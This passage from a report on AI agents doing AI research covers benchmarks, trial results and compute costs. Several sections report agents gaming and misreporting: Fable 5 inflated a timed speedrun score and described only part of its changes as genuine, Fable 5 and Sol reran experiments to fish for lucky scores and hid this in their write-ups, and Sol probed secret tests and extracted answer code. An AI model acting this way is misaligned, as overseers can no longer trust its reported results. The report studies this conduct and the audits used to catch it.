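Fable 5 also cheated more than the other two models. The test's timer showed an improvement of 22%, nearly three times the real figure. Fable moved data preparation to before the clock started, kept resubmitting the same solution in the hope of getting a faster machine, and added a 60-second pause to let the GPU cool before the timed run. In its notes, it called only its other improvements "genuine". It often used these tricks after it had declared the work finished and the scaffold had told it to continue.

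The researchers had to audit Fable's solution by hand and run it 200 times to find the real gain. By contrast, an AI monitor checked Prime Intellect's runs every hour and found no cheating in hundreds of reports. Prime Intellect's agents had to reduce the number of training steps, which is harder to manipulate than running time, and a script they couldn't edit checked each claimed record on eight fixed seeds.

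Later models have probably improved further. METR (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2 and called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. But METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

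### People working with an agent

An expenditure horizon compares people with agents that work alone, but researchers can also use agents as assistants. If they choose well when to use one, the combination should do at least as well as people or agents alone. The obvious test, comparing people who have AI with people who don't, has become difficult because developers who expect AI to help them a lot are less willing to join a study that might make them work without it.

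METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem by giving every participant an AI model, randomly assigned as either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants in this pilot had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

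Random assignment is an advantage over surveys in which researchers guess how much AI helps them, because it prevents the more skilled participants from choosing the better model. But the result comes from one task with a clear score, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports. The experiment also compared one model with the next, so it didn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI.

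If the easy gains come first, as in the apple-picking model, using the 3.6 hours that Fable 5 saved for more work may add little to the final result, so a 1.8-fold speedup doesn't mean 1.8 times the improvement. Active hours also leave out the tokens and computing the agent uses while its user is doing something else. At $150 an hour, 3.6 hours of labor are worth $540, so using Fable 5 saved money only if it added less than $540 per person in token and computing costs.

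## Experiments on how agents spend a compute budget

An agent can write a new experiment in minutes, but running it may take hours, so the agent will never test most of its ideas. In one test, an agent ranked its ideas before running any of them, and in about 15 hours it matched the result it usually reached in 24. Trying ideas on small models first saves even more time, but the best option for a small model is sometimes wrong for a large one.

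Choosing experiments well matters more as they get longer. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), about an agent that trains a 30-billion-parameter model, points out that small research loops depend on cheap retries, which become too expensive when one run takes weeks. At November 2026 median prices, two weeks on eight H200s cost about $12,400, the same as about 37,000 five-minute experiments on an H100.

### Ranking ideas before running them

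Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, added a ranking step to an existing research agent, AIRA-dojo. Each round then works like this:

1. The agent takes its best solution so far.
2. Its language model writes 15 possible changes to that solution.
3. A preference model compares the candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament. It sees their plans and code, along with earlier solutions and their scores.
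4. The agent runs only the winner and records its score.

The preference model is an ordinary language model with a special prompt and no extra training. It picks the better of two candidates because language models turned out to be unreliable at predicting scores. A second version can also run pilot experiments for five minutes before it chooses. The pilots are versions of the candidates with less data or shorter training, and they use up part of the agent's GPU time.

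The test used 20 tasks from AIRS-Bench, a benchmark based on published machine-learning papers. The agent had one H200 GPU for 24 hours per task and repeated each task ten times. The baseline was the same agent choosing among its candidates at random. A score of 0 matches the worst agent on record, and 1 matches the best published result.

| How the agent chose | Score after 24 hours | Hours to reach 0.684 |
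|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| Ranking only | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Ranking with pilots | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Running all 15, with the extra runs free | 0.748 | – |

The last row is an upper bound that no real agent could reach on this budget. Ranking alone achieved about 40% of the possible gain, and adding pilots raised that to 70%. Saving nine hours on an H200 is worth about $42 per task.

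The gain is an average, and individual runs varied a lot. A guided run beat an unguided one only about 59% of the time, and the 95% confidence intervals extended almost down to 50%. The time limit excluded the ranking model's reasoning time, which was 40 minutes per run. Including it lowers the score for ranking alone from 0.711 to 0.708. Foster and colleagues tested one agent with one model, Qwen3.6-27B, so other agents may gain more or less.

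Three frontier models picked the better of two solutions from earlier runs 65% to 67% of the time. Five minutes of pilot runs raised accuracy to 79%, and four hours raised it only to 84%. Even modest accuracy helps in a tournament. The best of 15 candidates has to win up to four rounds. If each comparison is independently right 65% of the time, that candidate wins the tournament about 18% of the time, compared with 7% for a random pick. At 79% accuracy, it wins 39% of the time.

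In an earlier attempt, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues' *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), a model picked the better of two solutions 61.5% of the time. It saw a description of the data but no results from earlier experiments. The model picked the best solution from a longer list only 31% of the time, but their agent still reached good solutions six times as fast.

Pilots can mislead if they leave out something the candidates need. Accuracy fell sharply when the pilot dropped the learning rate schedule or simplified the data augmentation, because many of the candidates relied on those parts to work.

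### Careful proposals and fast ones

A better model can also save experiments by proposing fewer bad ideas. Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with a faster model, Codex-Spark, on Karpathy's small language model. Each had six hours on the same H100, with five minutes of training per experiment. The loop kept 67% of GPT-5.4's changes and 17% of Codex-Spark's. Rejected changes wasted about 20 minutes of GPU time with GPT-5.4 and two hours with Codex-Spark.

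At 33 cents per run, each accepted change cost about 50 cents in GPU time with GPT-5.4 and $1.90 with Codex-Spark. Codex-Spark was faster, but it saved only 35 seconds per call, about a tenth of the time an experiment takes. Cerebras's conclusion in favor of the slower model is more believable because the company sells fast inference and had a commercial reason to prefer the faster one.

An agent can get a high acceptance rate by taking small, safe steps. GPT-5.4 raised a single setting, the share of training during which the learning rate falls, in steps from 0.5 to 0.95, and each successful step counted as an accepted change. The loop also kept changes that only tied the best score. GPT-5.4's 67% acceptance rate therefore doesn't mean that it was over 20 times better than Karpathy's agent, which kept 3% of its changes.

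The search method also affects how many experiments an agent needs. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave several methods up to 100 experiments each to shorten the training of a small language model. With Claude Opus 5, four of them cut the time from 600 seconds to 270, but they needed 12, 39, 50 and 99 experiments. Each experiment took up to ten minutes on an A100, so the computing cost at most $4 for the quickest method and $32 for the slowest. Across nine such goals, a simple method that tries one change at a time came second with both Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ahead of several far more elaborate systems.

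### Telling an agent its budget

Companies often cap the number of tokens an agent may use on a task. In a controlled trial, telling the agent about the cap so that it could plan didn't help.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, on repairing short Python functions. The main experiment used 136 tasks, with four runs per task in each of five conditions. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts at a fix. Because any extra sentence in a prompt can change what a model does, one group of runs got a placebo, a neutral sentence saying the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations. The experiment measured the share of runs that solved the task, the tokens used per solved task, and how much results varied between runs.

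| Condition | Solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No cap, but the prompt states one | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Cap, no extra sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, neutral sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, and the prompt states it | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Agents told about the cap solved 2.8 percentage points fewer tasks than those given the neutral sentence (95% confidence interval: 6.2 fewer to 0.7 more). A countdown of the remaining tokens didn't help either. Without the neutral sentence as a placebo, the trial would have shown a misleading benefit of 4.4 points from announcing the cap.

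The cap cut the tokens per solved task by a factor of twelve, but it lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points, and results varied more from run to run. A quarter of the uncapped runs continued until they hit a hidden limit of about 40,000 tokens, and these runs probably used most of the tokens. A looser cap might therefore have saved nearly as many tokens while solving more tasks. On a smaller set of tasks, the success rate rose from 63% when the budget allowed one attempt to 82% when it allowed four.

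Such a tight cap would often be a false economy for a research agent. Each additional task that the uncapped agent solved took about 47,000 extra tokens, which would cost 24 cents at an illustrative $5 per million, less than a five-minute run on an H100. The trial covered only short repairs by small models, so announcing a budget could affect a frontier model differently when it has to plan days of work.

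### Similar results at different prices

Two agents can get similar results at very different costs. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, gave agents research questions from 30 published studies, mostly about how language models behave, and withheld the methods and findings. The agents had to design and run their own experiments. The score, F1, combines precision *P*, the share of the agent's claims that match the study's findings, with recall *R*, the share of those findings that the agent recovered:

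*F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)*

| Agent | Model | F1 (out of 100) | Total model cost | Average per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | $12.67 | $0.84 |
| Codex | GPT-5, medium effort | 41.9 | $2.21 | $0.15 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 37.9 | $10.74 | $0.72 |

Claude Code cost almost six times as much as Codex and scored five points higher. That lead is uncertain, because each beat the other on 15 of the 30 tasks. The scaffold also made a big difference. OpenHands and Codex both used GPT-5, but OpenHands cost nearly five times as much and scored lower. Codex took fewer steps and used fewer tokens.

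The cost of Codex is an estimate from its token count. Dividing the table's totals by its averages gives about 15 tasks instead of 30, though the ratio between the agents' costs is the same either way. The runs date from August 2025, so they are weak evidence of which company's agent is the better buy now. The costs also leave out computing. An hour on the test's server, which had eight A100s, would cost about $15.50 at the November 2026 median price, more than either agent's model use cost for the whole benchmark.

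### Screening ideas on small models

Karpathy suggests screening ideas on small models and running only the ones that do well at full size. This saves the most money when results on small models predict results on large ones well. In a hypothetical example, an agent has 100 ideas, five of which would improve a large model. A small test takes five minutes on one H100 ($0.33), and a full test takes a day on eight H100s ($753).

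| Screening | Full-size runs | Improvements found | Cost per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 | $15,060 |
| Passes 80% of good ideas, 10% of bad ones | 13.5 | 4 | $2,550 |
| Passes 40% of good ideas, 10% of bad ones | 11.5 | 2 | $4,350 |
| Passes 10% of both | 10 | 0.5 | $15,130 |

Screening ideas with small runs greatly reduces the compute needed per improvement, even when the screen is mediocre, because small runs use almost no compute. A useless screen barely changes the compute per improvement, but it rejects nine out of ten good ideas, and nobody finds out because the rejected ideas are never run at full size.

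Results from small models can be used to rank training datasets fairly well. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 datasets. In about 80% of pairs, the dataset that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at one billion. Training the smaller model takes about 2% of the computing needed for the larger one, so testing all 25 datasets at the smaller size takes little more than half the computing of one full-size run. However, accuracy depended on the measure used, and scores on some benchmarks were hard to predict at any size.

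A model can be too small to predict how a larger one will behave. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes to training data had similar effects on models trained with up to 175 times less computing, but that models 370 times smaller tended to predict poorly. Forecasting how well one fixed recipe will do can work over a wider range. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters using a thousandth of the computing. It is harder for an agent to tell apart two recipes that perform almost equally well.

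### When rankings flip

Suppose option B beats option A by *m* on a small model, and A gains *c* relative to B as the model grows. The ranking flips if *c* is larger than *m*. Repeating the small runs improves the estimate of *m* but gives no information about *c*, so an agent can be very sure which option is better on the small model and still be wrong about the large one.

*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found such a reversal when it varied how often a model sees the same training data. At 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24. At 80 million, little more than twice the size, 24 repetitions were better by 0.139. The ten-week study of image models found similar reversals. Removing drop-path, a technique that randomly skips parts of the network during training, raised accuracy by 0.46 points on the small model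 but lowered it by 0.60 on the larger one, which also had a harder dataset.

Rankings can also flip because of a setting that has nothing to do with size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 datasets and found that a slightly different learning rate could reverse the order of two of them on the same small model. A simplified version of their explanation looks at a single training step with learning rate η:

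*change in loss ≈ −aη + bη²*

Here *a* measures how well the dataset's updates suit the test data, and *b* measures the effect of overshooting. If dataset 1 has both the larger *a* and the larger *b*, it is better only when the learning rate η is below *(a₁ − a₂) ÷ (b₁ − b₂)*. The large model's developers will tune the learning rate for whichever dataset they use, so a comparison at one arbitrary rate can make the worse dataset look better.

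At standard learning rates, the correlation between small-model and large-model rankings of datasets was below 0.75. Training the small models at rates typically 10 to 100 times lower raised it above 0.92. Choosing a dataset based on small runs at standard rates could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25. As a rough comparison, the best new design in *Auto-Research Arena* lowered training loss by 0.13, so one bad choice of data could outweigh the gain from a successful search. The largest model in the dataset comparison had only one billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the low-rate method works at frontier scale.

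Short training runs cause a similar problem. *Auto-Research Arena* took six programs that agents had developed with ten-minute runs and trained each for an hour. Four of them stayed ahead of the original program for 42 to 51 minutes, but all six finished behind it. The agents had tuned the learning rate to fall early, which suits a ten-minute run but makes a longer one learn very slowly. But when an agent combined and adapted ideas from these searches using hour-long runs, the new program beat the original, with a prediction error of 0.911 bits per byte compared with the original's 0.930.

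Some improvements still work on larger models but help less. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers, the methods that update a model's weights. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice, a smaller advantage than on smaller models. Many of the larger speedups in earlier papers came from comparing a new method with a poorly tuned old one. An agent that tunes only its own idea would make the same mistake. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Muon, the method from the NanoGPT speedrun, got worse as models grew, while a variant called D-Muon did well in every setting.

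Only larger runs can show whether a result holds for larger models, as *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* also argues. An agent could test its best few ideas at two or three intermediate sizes and drop those whose advantage shrinks as size increases. It should also run a few rejected ideas at a larger size to check whether screening is discarding good ones. These checks use some of the compute that screening saves, and the more often improvements depend on size, the less small experiments can speed up work on frontier models.

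## Trials of open-ended research with large budgets

In 2026 several groups gave agents real research problems, days to work on them and, in the largest trials, thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents handled almost all the engineering, but they rarely matched human researchers' results on the same problems. They dropped ideas after weak tests, and some reported gains that weren't real.

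All of these trials let the agent choose its method, and some also let it decide what would count as an answer.

### Shadow evaluations

In a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of an unpublished research paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have memorized the findings or look them up, and the graders have already spent months on the question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method because ordinary peer review is so inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones.

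Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from the UK AI Security Institute, is about whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other, from the University of Toronto, is about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The task was to build an alarm that, without access to the right answers, goes off when new data make the predictions worse, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

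Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU credits, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers helped set the budgets so that the agents would have enough computing to answer the questions properly.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who answered a question about likely failures had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. People stepped in only to repair a bug in OpenClaw, extend the original five-day deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

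The papers' authors rejected both results.

| | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

The agent working on personality picked five traits by hand, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each trait in the model's output. It had trained the model on text full of such words, so the measure was partly circular. The agent working on TabPFN tried several warning signals from inside the model. When none of them worked, it concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

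Both graders said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. One grader was also interested in a minor finding that training a model to imitate only the style of harmful answers didn't make it behave badly in general.

### How the agents used their time and money

The personality agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed its approach again, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both tested their ideas on small datasets, often ones they had made up or picked by hand. Small tests easily miss real effects. If each test detects a real effect only 40% of the time, for example, an agent with two good ideas will reject both 36% of the time. The agents also tried their most ambitious ideas first, so each hasty rejection left them with something less interesting.

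Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000 budgets. One spent a little over $1,000 on model use and the other about $1,200. One agent declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper again.

That reviewer was a separate copy of the model that was given only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims but did not rethink the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool that reviewed their early drafts favorably. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tests agents on writing whole papers, concludes that this tool can't be trusted on its own and that compute is not the bottleneck.

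Developers could use a reliable AI reviewer's verdicts to train better research agents. But these two papers can't show whether the reviewer was reliable, because both were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems. They ran Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, which restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. Sol had the opposite budgeting problem to the first agent and used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money switching between hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. Sol found a real dataset to work with, while the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to its data. But its experiments were still too small, and it contributed nothing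 new.

### What two papers can support

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail. Before the trial, the collaborators' median estimate of an agent's chance of writing an acceptable paper was 30%. At that rate, two attempts would both fail about half the time. At 95% confidence, two failures in two attempts are compatible with any success rate up to 78%.

The grades and the reasons for them are better evidence than the count. Neither paper came close to acceptance, and two experts on unrelated topics similarly criticized the choice of data and the reasoning. More time or computing would probably not have fixed those problems.

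The graders weren't neutral, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely. The design may also have encouraged weak papers, because it required the agent to submit something and gave it no way to report failure. This may be why the TabPFN agent presented its failed attempts as a negative result.

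### Searching for a method as good as SDPO

Epoch AI's InnovationEval compares an agent's result with a number from a published paper, so it doesn't rely on a grader's opinion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first test. The agents had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after its initial training on text. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and measured how much of SDPO's improvement over a strong older method each agent achieved.

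Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $11,800 at the November 2026 median price if they were H100 hours. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the gain, but its method made training much slower, and part of its score came from repeating runs until one went well. Without the repeats, and with the same training time for both methods, Sol's share fell to 15%. That small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

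While Epoch AI was finishing this work, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch AI tested two of them and also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of the gain after adjustments |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No gain |
| Claude Fable 5, separate experiment | Had the full paper | Fell short of SDPO |
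| GPT-6 Astra | Apparently memorized | Highest score, but still short of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Apparently memorized | Tried SDPO, gave it up, and fell short |

These later runs suggest that a lack of ideas wasn't the only problem. GPT-6 Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" and rebuilt part of the method, which is probably why it scored highest. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several bad results. The method works, so the bad results probably came from how the agent implemented or tuned it. Weaker models in Prime Intellect's speedrun tests also dropped useful techniques, because of bugs in their own code.

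Fable 5's score may understate what the model can do. Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities at frontier AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues didn't test it. The same limits may have applied in Epoch AI's test, though they can't explain Sol's result.

### The cost of checking misreported results

Both of the original InnovationEval agents made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated training runs with almost no changes and used the best scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Running each method again with new random seeds exposes lucky scores but takes more computing.

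The write-ups also described each new mechanism at length without saying that it did very little or that it came from earlier work. Someone who knows the field has to compare the write-up with published methods to discover that a method is old, because re-running the code can't reveal this.

Sol also cheated in other tests. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. Sol cheated so often that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

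The shadow evaluations went better in this respect. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims that the data didn't support. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. One possible reason is that these agents had no metric to improve.

Honest results still need checking. Researchers on the shadow evaluations spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, mostly to learn why the agents had failed. Checking only whether a paper is sound would take less time, but eight hours of an expert's work at $150 an hour would still cost $1,200, as much as either Opus 4.8 agent spent on its own model. If one paper in ten were good and each took eight hours to check, checking would add $12,000 to the cost of every good paper.

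### Redesigning ten training algorithms

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) tested whether agents can improve the way a model learns. Each of its ten tasks starts with working code from a research project. The projects' topics include reinforcement learning, training a model to write code, and pruning, which removes some of a model's weights.

An agent has four hours on one B300 GPU to improve the code, guided by a quick approximate score. Chi and colleagues then run the finished code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model on a test the agent couldn't run. At the November median price, the full 16 hours would cost $149. The language models running the agents cost about $18 per attempt.

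To combine ten different measures, Chi and colleagues gave the original code a score of 0.1 and a theoretically perfect result a score of 1. For results better than the original, the formula is

*score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (new result − original result) ÷ (perfect result − original result)*

In the pruning task, the scoring formula uses the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts text better. The best agents reduced perplexity from 53.4 to 13.0, for a score of 0.42.

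The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166, or about 7% of the way from the original code to a perfect result. In 124 attempts the agent scored below 0.1, which means it made the code worse or left no working model. The scale makes the successes look small because a perfect result, a perplexity of 1, would require predicting every word with certainty, which is impossible with ordinary text. Chi and colleagues didn't test people, so the scores can't be used to compare agents with researchers.

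Progress was uneven. Two of the ten tasks accounted for about 70% of the improvement, and the average on the other eight was only 0.12. When the task was to fine-tune a model that writes code, only one of 29 attempts made a noticeable improvement.

In the other task with large gains, agents had to improve a reinforcement learning method that trained a model to solve a board puzzle. The model solved 17% of the puzzles when trained with the original method. Several agents raised this to 100% by generating many puzzles, working out the best moves, and training the model to copy them. This was clever, but it didn't improve reinforcement learning, which is most useful when nobody can supply the right moves.

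| System | Average score | Median model cost for all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.250 | $181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.191 | $434 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.174 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.145 | $98 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.135 | $129 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.117 | $48 |

Spending doesn't explain this ranking. Opus 5 came first at less than half the cost of Sol, and Kimi K3 came third at the lowest cost of all. Letting a model reason for longer did raise its score. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the average roughly doubled, from 0.094 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.204 at the highest, while the median cost per task rose about twentyfold, from $1.69 to $34.60.

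More than half of the submissions changed only how the training ran, for example its length or learning rate. The rest also changed how the model learned, such as the loss it minimized or the examples it learned from. Submissions that changed the learning method averaged 0.226, and those that did not averaged 0.126. Without the board puzzle, the averages were 0.182 and 0.128. Better models changed the learning method more often, so some of the gap comes from the models' ability rather than the kind of change.

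Some of the best submissions began by building a way to measure progress. In a task about averaging the weights of 72 models, one agent cut the time needed to test a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38 seconds, which let it compare five methods properly. Another agent's first pruning attempt gave a very poor perplexity of 572. The agent traced this to a step that overwrote the data the pruning code was supposed to read, fixed the bug, and lowered the perplexity to about 13.

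### One success in fifteen attempts

*ResearchGym* shows that agents were unreliable on much smaller budgets. It takes five highly rated papers from 2025 and removes each paper's new method from the code, but leaves the data, the tests and the older methods. An agent then has up to 24 hours on one GPU and $10 to $20 of model use to find a better method.

An agent using GPT-5 made three attempts at each paper, 15 in all. It beat the older methods in only one attempt, in which it also beat the published method, a technique for explaining predictions about data that change over time. On average it completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks, and it made little progress after the first nine hours. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

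The agents were impatient, too confident in weak ideas, and bad at managing time. These failures resembled those in the shadow evaluations. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al.) found similar impatience and poor use of resources in models from the same period.

A low success rate is tolerable when a computer can recognize a success. If one attempt in 15 succeeds, an agent would need 34 independent attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success. The model use would cost $340 to $680, and a program could check the results. If an expert had to spend a day judging each result instead, the labor would cost about $41,000. In practice, repeated attempts at one problem aren't independent, and the agent may have had almost no chance on the other four papers.

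### Newer models and research with a clear score

These trials hold agents to a high standard because they leave out the many human projects that fail and never become papers. InnovationEval and *ResearchGym* compare agents with published successes, and the shadow evaluations used papers that their authors thought good enough to submit. A researcher with six days and $3,000 might also have written a bad paper, but no trial gave people the same question, budget and deadline as the agent.

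The shadow evaluations measured the scaffold as well as the model. In a comment on Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a reader argued that budgeting time and knowing when to stop exploring depend on the whole system. A better scaffold can stop an agent from finishing early, as the scaffold in the Codex run did, but the agent in that run still ran weak experiments. After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their OpenClaw scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on a single run and didn't fix the basic problems.

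A stronger objection is that Kirgis and colleagues tested older models. They supported their findings with an Epoch AI test in which models such as Opus 4.8 failed to get better at a complex board game after 30 tries. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 have since become the first models to improve substantially over ten games. A model that learns from failed games might also learn more from failed experiments, but nobody has repeated the shadow evaluations with these models.

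AI models may be improving more slowly at choosing good questions than at designing studies. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This agrees with METR's November tests, in which the best model was only borderline at designing evaluations. Hall and Myers also cite a more optimistic analysis, according to which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

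Other recent tests are less encouraging. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported how five models performed on a test of the same name, which has 25 machine-learning problems. Agents had 12 hours and access to H100s, and designed their own experiments and measures. All five models fell below the target. In October, Epoch AI asked whether models could do its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) answered "not yet" in *The Epoch Brief*.

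AI companies also may not need agents to do open-ended research. Much of their work has a clear score, such as the time needed to train a model or the cost of running it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, expect agents to speed up work on efficiency but not to bring about rapid progress across all of AI.

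A clear score helps, but these trials show that it isn't enough. InnovationEval, *AI4AI-Bench* and *ResearchGym* all had numerical scores, but agents still mostly failed to find new methods that worked. Agents do best when many small changes can each raise the score a little, as in a speedrun.

OpenRSI, a research community working with several universities, is preparing much larger trials in which agents develop full-scale models. The largest sample task needs 20,864 H100-hours per run, or about $82,000 at the November median. The tasks have fixed scores, so they will test agents' ability to manage big experiments more than their ability to choose good questions. Measuring how reliable the agents are will also be expensive, since 15 runs of the largest task, as many as GPT-5 made in *ResearchGym*, would cost about $1.2 million.

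## Records from inside AI companies

By October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of coding agents a day, about twice what an expert at $150 an hour earns in eight hours. Without human help, the agents finished almost half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Outside evaluators estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the increase to AI. These companies use research agents on a far larger scale than anyone running a published test, but they choose what to release, and most of their figures have more than one explanation.

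### Spending on agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use agents. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* came out on September 6, 2026, and a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on November 18. The company says it wants the public to be able to follow its progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

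The table shows the median and 90th percentile, across researchers, of the value of their agents' tokens at API prices. The March figure comes from Tunguz (2026), and the July figure from dev.ua's *OpenAI revealed how much its researchers spend on programming AI agents*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the October figures and their growth since September, which imply the September figures.

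| Date in 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | – |
| July | $162 | – |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | about $1,480 | about $11,200 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimated this doubling time for Epoch AI by fitting curves that allow the growth rate to change. Usage can't keep doubling this fast for long, because after another year at this rate the median researcher would be using almost $10 million worth of tokens a day.

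At $150 an hour, the rate METR and Anthropic used for skilled researchers, an eight-hour day costs $1,200. The daily cost of the median researcher's agents therefore rose from half a day's pay in August to two days' pay, or $2,400, in October. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, more than the $500,000 salary of the engineer in Jensen Huang's example. OpenAI probably pays many of its researchers more than $150 an hour, so the ratio of agent costs to actual pay may be lower.

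The median also understates total spending, because the heaviest users spend so much. If the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day in October and the next 40% at least $2,400, the average was at least $3,260 a day per user. But API prices overstate what OpenAI pays to run its own models.

The same $2,400 would rent about 25 H100s for 24 hours at the November median price. Experiments accounted for most of the cost in METR's speedrun tests. Inference is no longer a minor cost at OpenAI, but the September report gives no comparable figure for experiment compute, so it's unclear whether experiments still cost more there.

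Some of the increase in spending may not reflect more work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says spending can also rise when researchers switch to more expensive models, or when a model or its scaffold uses more tokens for the same job. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the median person may run few experiments.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

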